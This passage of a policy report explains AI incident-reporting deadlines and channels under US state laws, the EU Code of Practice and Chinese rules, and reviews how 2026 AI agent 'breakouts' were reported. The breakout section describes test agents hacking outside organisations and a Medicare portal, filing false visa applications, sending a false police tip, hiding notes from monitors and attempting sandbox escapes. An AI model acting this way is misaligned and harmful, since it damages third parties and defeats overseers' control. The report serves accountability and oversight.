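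All three states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The authority doesn't have to be Cal OES, and an online form may be a poor way to reach emergency responders. It isn't clear that this emergency notice replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would file that too.

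The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out New York's deadlines. Reports go to an office that the law firm Davis Polk described as "as-yet-unnamed", which developers will pay for through fees. Since 2017, its parent department has required the banks and insurers it supervises to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. The department should therefore know how to handle hurried, incomplete reports, though it has much less experience with AI models.

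The EU's deadlines depend on the harm. After becoming aware of its model's involvement, a signatory has:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

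The deadline for reporting a death is twice as long as the one for reporting a theft of data, probably because a breach or a power failure may still be spreading, so the authorities gain more from hearing about it quickly.

These deadlines bind only companies that have signed the Code. The AI Act itself requires providers of general-purpose models to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it would have to decide what counts as undue delay and defend that judgment to the AI Office.

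China's 2023 rules require providers to report unlawful content and misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, providers must also remove the content and retrain or adjust the model where necessary. Rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, also require providers to keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. These duties apply even if no one is harmed, so an illegal political joke could be reportable. A theft of model weights would more naturally come under China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which since November 2025 have required most network operators to report serious incidents within four hours.

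### Who receives reports in Washington

The US federal government has no equivalent address. No federal law designates an agency to receive reports of AI incidents, and the Accord directs the companies' internal reports to their own boards. The most obvious candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. That request concerns who supervises the center's staff and doesn't establish that developers should report incidents to CAISSI or the White House office.

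For now, the developer in the invented case would have to use the channels open to any company. The FBI investigates computer break-ins and the theft of trade secrets, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps victims of cyberattacks. Either agency might not know what a criminal could do with a frontier model, so the developer would have to explain this.

A federal channel could eventually replace most of the separate state reports. Under each of the three state laws, compliance with federal reporting standards can be accepted if those standards are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A federal guidance document could qualify, so the federal government could create this channel without new legislation. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept the federal standards only if they also required independent audits.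 The federal government may be in no hurry to act. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Reporting before the facts are complete

A developer should send its first report before it finishes investigating. In the invented case, engineers might need six weeks to find out how the thieves got in. The police would know about one attack on one factory. If the developer told nobody else, the agencies that protect other factories wouldn't know that criminals had a powerful model and could run it without the developer's filters. During those weeks, other companies might also delete logs that could help identify the thieves.

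The rules allow incomplete reports. Signatories of the Code report "to the best of their knowledge", may give approximate dates, and must record which information they do not yet have. The state laws let developers file amended reports. The European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal was unsure whether this would hold in practice.

Early reports can contain errors. The developer might accuse an employee whose password the thieves had stolen, or tell the authorities that the danger had passed when a second copy of the weights was already online. It can reduce this risk by separating what it knows from what it suspects and stating when it last checked each fact.

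The seven items for a first report to the AI Office are:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

For the paint factory, these could fit on two pages. The developer would name the model and its version, describe the worker's burns, and explain how it matched the suspect's files to its own weights. It would report that it had closed off the storage system and changed the access keys, but did not yet know how the thieves got in. Under the last item, it might recommend warning other factories that use the same control system. That recommendation could be the most useful part of the report, because the developer knows better than the authorities what its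 model can do.

The European Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Since signatories report in stages, act legal would have expected the form to have a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. A developer can avoid confusion by stating the stage at the top of the report.

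### Updates and the final report

Signatories of the Code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. Within 60 days of the resolution, they must send a final report, which adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from their monitoring, such as earlier near misses.

A root-cause analysis has to go beyond the immediate cause. If thieves used an employee's password to steal a model's weights, the analysis must also explain why one password was enough to copy all of them and why no alarm stopped the transfer. When a model's output has contributed to an incident, the analysis must cover the inputs that produced it and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. For a jailbreak, this could mean finding out which classifier scored the conversation, what score it gave and why the system let the answer through.

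Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer could therefore close the case while the thieves still had the weights, since no corrective measure can recall every copy. There is also no fixed deadline for resolving the incident, so a slow developer could postpone its root-cause analysis for a year, though it would have to keep sending updates.

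The three state laws do not require updates, a final report or a root-cause analysis. A developer that learns more "may" amend its first report. After the theft, California might receive one short paragraph and never learn how the thieves got in.

### Every deadline in the invented case

The table assumes that the developer sends its first EU report on Friday, February 5, and resolves the incident on Monday, April 12.

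| Deadline in 2027 | What is due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, February 2, 09:00 | Emergency notice to the police or another suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery that the incident poses this risk |
| Thursday, February 4, 09:00 | Report to New York's Department of Financial Services | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief |
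| Thursday, February 4, 09:00 | Reports to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Saturday, February 6 | First report to the AI Office on the theft | Awareness of the model's involvement in the breach |
| Tuesday, February 16 | Report to Cal OES | Discovery of the incident |
| Tuesday, February 16 | First report to the AI Office on the injury | Awareness of the model's involvement in the injury |
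| Friday, March 5, and Friday, April 2 | Updates to the AI Office | The first report, then each update |
| Friday, June 11 | Final report to the AI Office | Resolution of the incident |

The emergency notice depends on what could happen next, because the worker has already been injured. If the thieves can still run the model and have shown they are willing to attack factories, the developer should assume the 24-hour rule applies. The police already know about the attack, but the developer may be the first to realize that other factories are at risk.

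One report to the AI Office by February 6 can cover both the theft and the injury. EU rules on calculating time limits generally move a Saturday deadline to the next working day, but they may not apply to a voluntary code, so the developer would be safer filing on Friday.

The deadlines here all run from the same time only because the developer learned everything at once. If it had discovered the theft on Thursday, January 21, and heard about the factory on February 1, its report on the theft would have been due in Brussels by January 26. The ordinary deadlines in the three states would not have changed, because under their laws the theft became reportable only when it led to an injury.

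If the developer has good evidence of the incident on February 1 but does not confirm it until February 8, New York's and Illinois's deadlines would still fall on February 4, and the Code's would still run from February 1, because none of them requires certainty. But in California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on February 8 and had until February 23.

If the worker died on February 9, the Code's ten-day deadline for deaths would apply. The text doesn't make clear whether the ten days would run from the death or from February 1, when the developer learned of its model's role. The developer could avoid the question by telling the AI Office about the death immediately.

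### What governments do with a report

Cal OES must review every report from a developer, but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 allows Cal OES or the state's attorney general to pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other California agencies, but doesn't require them to. Before passing one on, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list of recipients leaves out other states and foreign governments, so if the next target were a factory in Ohio, the warning would probably have to go through the federal government.

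The law also gives Cal OES no power to demand more details from a developer or order it to restrict a model. The office could use its cybersecurity center to warn companies at risk, which might help a good deal. But it might not hear about the theft until February 16, by which time the thieves would have had at least two weeks to use the model.

New York's office can send reports to any other government body and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. In Illinois, the emergency agency and the attorney general must both review each report, and either can send it to the same kinds of recipients as in California.

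According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers from August 2, 2026, include requesting information, accessing a model and recalling it. The AI Office could therefore follow up a vague report with questions, while Cal OES would have to rely on the developer's cooperation.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government body receiving safety information must be able to keep it secure, understand it, act on it and remain independent. The paper says that governments would need considerable time and talent to develop these abilities. It also suggests that specialized agencies might be the best recipients for some reports, such as a biosecurity agency for a report about a pathogen. This is sensible, because an emergency office can organize an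 evacuation but may not be able to judge whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work. But developers would then have to choose among more agencies in a crisis, unless one office received every report and forwarded it to the right specialists.

The state laws do not require an agency to warn other AI developers, although a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. Kolt and colleagues proposed sharing information about risks, harms and safeguards only with developers that also contribute reports. This would give companies an incentive to report, but it would exclude some developers that badly need the warnings, so an agency might reasonably make an exception for urgent dangers.

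The public will learn much less. Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not expressly require Cal OES to publish the report, though reports to the Legislature usually become public. New York's annual reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029.

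These reports may contain very little if incidents are rare. Only a handful of companies train models above the legal threshold, so even an anonymous account of a single theft of model weights might identify the company. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could still publish the number and types of incidents, and how long developers took to report them.

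### How notifications go wrong

With so many channels, a developer can easily send a report to the wrong place or miss a required recipient. It might call the police within 24 hours but forget Cal OES, or notify Illinois's emergency agency but not its attorney general. It might send everything to a contact at CAISSI, which would not satisfy any of the state laws. A more dangerous mistake would be to report an imminent attack on a Friday night through an online portal that nobody checks until Monday. Companies can find such problems in advance through drills in which staff look up every recipient and confirm that the contact details still work.

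Companies may also start counting the deadline too late. In the invented case, the security team knows the main facts at 09:00 on Monday. If it first briefs the company's lawyers at 14:00 on Wednesday, and they count 72 hours from then, the reports to New York and Illinois will arrive 53 hours late. The lawyers may honestly believe that the company "determined" only on Wednesday that an incident had occurred. But New York's deadline can also run from when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the security team had those facts on Monday.

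Some reports arrive on time but lack the technical detail an agency needs. "An unauthorized party accessed one of our models" might pass as a short and plain statement, but it doesn't reveal whether the party used a stolen password to chat with the model or copied its weights. Closing the account would end the danger in the first case but not in the second. State officials would have to ask which it was, and they might not get an answer. A developer could help by attaching the seven items it has already prepared for the AI Office and naming an engineer who can explain them.

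Reports to different governments may also contradict one another. New York might receive a report of one injury on February 4, and California a report of three on February 16, because two more workers had gone to hospital in between. Both reports would be honest, but an official who compared them might suspect the company of hiding something. The company can prevent this by keeping one dated record of the facts, drawing every report from it, and sending corrections to everyone who received the earlier version. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The dated record would help show what the company believed at the time.

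Finally, a report can help attackers. A complete account of a jailbreak includes the prompt that makes it work, and each agency that receives a copy is another place the prompt could leak from. Exempting the report from public records requests does not protect it from hackers. A developer can describe the kind of weakness in its main report and send the working prompt over a secure connection only to specialists who need to reproduce the jailbreak. It should also leave out the names of users and victims unless the recipient needs them.

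## How the incidents of 2026 were reported

The best-documented incidents of 2026 were breakouts, in which AI agents that a company was training or testing interfered with outside systems. No customer was misusing the agents. Few of these incidents clearly fell under a reporting law, so developers largely decided whether and when to tell anyone. The people affected often waited months to hear, mainly because developers had not noticed what their agents were doing.

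### Six cases

In July, two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted "roughly two and a half days", according to Hugging Face, quoted in Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about it for several days. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they found out after an internal investigation, when OpenAI asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been, because someone had used them to attack Hugging Face. The news was public by July 22.

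Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal with aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the response, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information (Ortutay, *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

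On September 11, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not sent the AI Office a formal incident report, though the office knew about the case and was in contact with the company.

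Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington. *The Indian Express* described the case in September as the first known breakout by Google's AI.

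Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incidents dated from April, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Another model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 false visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company told the department on October 8, after discovering the problem in late September. The department had not processed any of the applications. In a report published late on October 9, Anthropic confirmed that one of its models had also sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia.

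The first table gives the main dates, with Australian dates for the Medicare case. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Those affected heard from the developer | A government heard | The public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July, after the 4th | July, several days later | July | AI Office, by mid-September | By July 22 |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 | September 24 |
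| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | — | — | No formal report to the AI Office by September 18 | September 11, from outside researchers |
| Google and three companies | Around July | — | — | — | September |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From April | Late July | — | — | July 30 |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 8 | October 9 |

The second table converts these dates into delays in days. Where only the month is known, the range covers every possible date.

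| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to first notice | Event to public disclosure | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Several | — | 18 at most | Detection |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 54 at most | 29 at least | 97 | Detection, then judgment and channel |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | — | — | 103–133 | Detection or judgment |
| Google and three companies | — | — | Almost 60 | Judgment |
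| Anthropic's earliest test incidents | 81–120 | 10 at most | 91–120 | Detection |
| Anthropic's visa application in May | 113–152 | 8–17 | 131–161 | Detection |
| Anthropic's visa applications in August | 21–60 | 8–17 | 39–69 | Detection |

### Slow detection

Companies found several of these incidents by reviewing old records. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing what Information Age called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In response to the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one. Most of the events happened between April and August, but the public heard about them between July and October. A large number of disclosures in one month may therefore reflect more searching by companies rather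 than worse behavior by their agents.

OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how its agents compromised an internal server and caused an outage in early July. According to Willison, the company revoked the stolen credentials and fixed the flaw the agents had used. The agents then exploited a different flaw. The outage was arguably a near miss, and a closer look at the agents' activity might have prevented the intrusion.

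It is less clear whether anyone saw warning signs at Anthropic. On August 10, members of the US House of Representatives asked the company whether anyone there or at Irregular, the contractor involved, had noticed anything unusual in the test environments before July 23. A follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office said Anthropic's reply had not addressed this question, and asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic failed to detect the problem if nobody looked at the logs, and it also showed poor judgment if someone saw a model reach the internet in April and did not raise the alarm.

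A reporting deadline would not have shortened this part of the delay. The reporting period starts only once a developer has grounds to think an incident has happened, so a company with poor monitoring could take five months to notice a break-in and still report it on time.

### Waiting to report

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after learning of the Medicare break-in to tell Australia. According to Fischer and Presta, the company later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the incident and its response.

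The delay mattered because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until the agency fixed it. Services Australia's security staff tested the portal and confirmed on September 15, 88 days after the break-in, that the flaw was still there. OpenAI had enough information to warn Services Australia well before it knew everything its agent had done.

None of the deadlines described earlier covered this event, but they are useful for comparison. Counting from August 12, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on August 15, the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches on August 17, and California's 15-day deadline on August 27. OpenAI's email arrived two weeks after the last of these dates. Anthropic reported the visa applications faster. It would have missed the two shorter deadlines but may have met California's, depending on when in late September it discovered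 the applications.

The RubyGems case is harder to judge because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what the agents did. There may have been little to report if the agents only retrieved public information, but if they tried to exploit a flaw, even unsuccessfully, the registry's operators had good reason to want to know. OpenAI also did not report its agents' use of a German-language website as an improvised message board. It did report the Hugging Face intrusion, which appears to be its most serious known incident. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting its duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly.

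OpenAI announced a new internal framework for faster reporting on September 16. Nine days later it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to Ortutay, OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise. The more alarming discovery again came from outside the company. On the same day, the AI evaluation lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

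Google's delay in telling the public is a different kind of failure from a delay in telling victims. A developer can have good reasons to warn the affected companies first and stay quiet while they fix the weakness, since publicity might attract other attackers. That justifies a few weeks of silence more easily than two months, and it does not explain why Google told the public only when a newspaper asked. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed the unauthorized actions from its July tests on August 4, so it took at most 34 days. The institute probably had far fewer runs to search than a developer would, but it also had to disclose something embarrassing about its own tests.

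### The email to Services Australia

OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10. Staff first saw it about 35 hours later, at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

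The wording of OpenAI's message may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server follow instructions. Agencies receive many messages like this from researchers who have found a flaw and want to help. Further down, OpenAI said that the model had read parts of internal files and created a test file on the server, which means it had already broken in. The company also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A subject line saying that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government server would have been harder to overlook.

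OpenAI could also have telephoned Services Australia, whose cybersecurity operations center runs around the clock, so a call would probably have reached an analyst the same night. OpenAI had at least four weeks to find out whom to call, though a company that operates in dozens of countries may not already have a contact in each.

The Australian government was also responsible for part of the delay. Of the 97 days between the break-in and Albanese's announcement, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 more before it sent the email. The last 14 passed after the email arrived. A government that wants early warnings needs an address that developers can find easily, and someone who reads what arrives there and knows which officials to alert right away.

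### What counts as an incident

On September 26, Axios reported that companies were examining thousands of security incidents. That figure almost certainly does not refer to confirmed break-ins, because Anthropic's review of 141,000 runs had found three, and companies had publicly described few enough cases to list on a page.

The number makes more sense as a count of events that needed a closer look. A day before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how the company's agents had used internet access during training and evaluation. Unexpected use could range from reading public census data when an agent was not supposed to be online to attacking a government website. The company has to examine both kinds of event to tell them apart.

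Even confirmed cases are hard to count, as with the 19 actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could likewise be counted as 20 incidents, two (one for each month) or a single recurring fault.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta thought the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover the intrusion. Nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure failed, and the intrusion did not cause serious property damage or infringe fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

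The main argument for a duty to report rests on the European Commission's non-binding view that serious cybersecurity breaches count as reportable incidents. OpenAI would find that view hard to reject because it has signed the Code of Practice, which covers such breaches. An intrusion that lasted more than two days and used a previously unknown flaw seems serious in the ordinary sense.

OpenAI has a stronger defense in Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, and its technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

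However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on a real company's systems. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a test inside a closed environment, and that an accident does not turn it into real-world testing. The exemption is also weaker for any model already on the market at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were involved in Anthropic's incidents, so it could matter a good deal when these models became available.

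If the exemption applies, the law will not cover many of the events regulators most want to hear about, because developers often switch off safeguards during tests to see what a model can do.

Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the definition of an incident shared by California, New York and Illinois. Only California's law was in force in 2026. None of the six cases is known to have injured anyone, which rules out the categories that require death or injury, and none caused losses close to the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

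The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got around its controls and passed notes to one another where the company was not looking. A prosecutor might call that deception, but the agents may just have been using whatever tools helped them finish their tasks. California would also have to show that the behavior demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may still have filed a report with Cal OES as a precaution. The public might not know, because reports to the office are exempt from the state's public records law.

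### How governments responded

Albanese was extremely concerned about the Medicare breach and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). After the company apologized, he said it had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Australian media reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer would appear before a parliamentary inquiry in October.

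Australia also set up a taskforce and had government agencies carry out a rapid review. The incident strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027. The released messages also show that government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. A developer that shares its publication plans with a government can prevent this, though the government may then ask it to stay quiet for longer than the public interest requires.

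The US government reacted most strongly to Anthropic's visa applications. On October 9, the leaders of the White House Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said that the "notification and remediation process is not optional". They called it "a critical national security obligation" and warned all companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not describe enforcement or penalties.

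The statement requires companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" but does not define an incident or set a deadline in hours or days. Companies that took it literally might have to send the government every event in their reviews, including each time an agent read a public web page by mistake. The requirement's legal basis is also unclear. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the Accord, but the Accord's reported terms do not require companies to notify a government.

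Still, ignoring the statement could hurt a company. Besides Clayton, the Force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary, and AI developers have many reasons to stay on good terms with both. The leaders told Anthropic they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Anthropic published its report that evening, but did not go into detail about the government agencies involved, apart from the police in Philadelphia.

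The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. That period would end on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, will build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Including jailbreaks would go further than any of the three state laws. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the system may depend on companies' cooperation. In November, the Force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

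In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said in Dublin on October 14 that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She had said earlier that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, the security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

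Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organizations based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales if it finds that the company broke the rules.

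The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This may be an easier case for the Commission to make than one about late or missing reports, because it would not have to prove that a break-in without injuries was a "serious incident". It would still have to overcome the research exemption. Such a case could also end in a large fine without clarifying which break-ins developers must report.

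## Why companies report or stay silent

When no law clearly requires a report, as with most of the breakouts of 2026, a developer can weigh the downsides of reporting against what might happen if it stays silent. The company that reports bears most of the downsides, while competitors, governments and the public get most of the benefit.

### What a report costs

In a useful report, a company explains what failed, when it found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same details to establish what the company knew and when. Customers may also leave, and lawmakers may cite the report as a reason for stricter rules.

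Suppose that reporting a new jailbreak costs a developer $5 million, mostly in lost business, and saves ten competitors $1 million each, or $10 million in total. If all 11 companies reported one jailbreak each, every company would gain $5 million overall. But a company would gain $10 million if it read the others' reports and withheld its own.

People disagree about whether reporting incidents increases a company's legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database of AI incidents, thought a well-designed system would reduce that risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of learning from incidents helps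 it do so. Thierer and Jeanmarie could both be right, because the record would help a company that fixed the problem it reported but badly hurt one that reported a weak filter in March and had not fixed it when someone exploited it in June.

Silence can be expensive too, because the incident may come out anyway. Let c be the cost of reporting, p the probability that a hidden incident becomes known, D the damage to the company if it does, and F the fine for not reporting. Reporting is cheaper than silence if:

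p × (D + F) > c

Suppose c is $50 million, D is $100 million and F is $1 million. Reporting then makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is above about 50%. A fine of $600 million would lower that cutoff to 7%. If the fine stayed at $1 million but confidentiality reduced the cost of reporting to $10 million, the cutoff would be 10%. Managers rarely calculate this precisely, and some would report because they thought it was right, but a government can influence all of these quantities.

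In one recent case, the incident was almost certain to become public whatever either party did. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that did not exist, and impersonated its staff. No regulator required either organization to publish anything, but both released accounts on the same day. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this to each organization's certainty that the other would publish. Neely concedes that the evidence is thin, because both organizations are small and also had reputational reasons to be open. Google's behavior is at least consistent with this explanation, since it told the public about the three companies Gemini had hacked only after a newspaper asked.

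### Why careful monitoring can look bad

Suppose two developers each have 50 agent breakouts in a year, and both report every breakout they detect. If one detects 80% and the other 20%, the first reports 40 and the second 10, so the more careful company looks four times as dangerous to the public. Even if it halved its breakouts to 25, it would still report 20, twice as many as its competitor.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the false homicide tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. The criticism was fair, but a developer that never searched its records for such a tip would probably not have been criticized.

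Some companies may also deliberately keep less documentation because they fear lawsuits, as research cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) suggests. Requiring companies to keep logs would help, because they could then be punished for having no records as well as for hiding them.

The rate of misbehavior in tests is a fairer measure than the count. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate produces a large total. Anthropic has published some rates, including that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. A journalist could quote that number, but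 would have no such number for a competitor that published nothing.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. He said the government knows how safe flying is per mile. An AI agency could publish each company's breakouts per million agent runs, together with the share of planted test incidents that its monitoring caught. Dividing a company's reported breakouts by that share gives an estimate of how many it actually had. A company that reported 40 and caught 80% of the planted incidents would have had about 50 breakouts, as would a company that reported 10 and caught 20%.

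### Making reports cheaper

Confidentiality is the simplest way to reduce the harm that reporting can do to a company. All three state laws exempt reports from public records requests, which limits bad press, but the exemption does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy during a lawsuit. Confidentiality also makes it harder for other developers to learn from an incident and for customers to find out about the danger.

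The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 offers more protection to companies that report cyberattacks. Courts cannot admit these reports as evidence, and regulators cannot punish a company using information they got solely from its report. A plaintiff can still obtain the server logs and question the engineers. This seems a reasonable compromise for AI, though victims would have to spend more to establish what happened.

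Protection from lawsuits appears to make people more willing to report. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The survey measured what physicians expected to do rather than what they did, and companies concerned about their share price may respond differently from doctors concerned about their careers.

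New York took a more modest approach, letting companies qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what a third party controlled, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). This may encourage a developer to report before it knows who was at fault, but also to blame its contractor.

Governments can also be more lenient with companies that report promptly. Kolt and colleagues suggested safe harbors, rules that protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, recommended piloting safe harbors. If the protection is too broad, a careless company could avoid punishment by repeatedly reporting the same fault. Lawmakers could exclude deliberate violations from the protection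 and withdraw it from companies that do not fix the faults they report.

### Making silence more expensive

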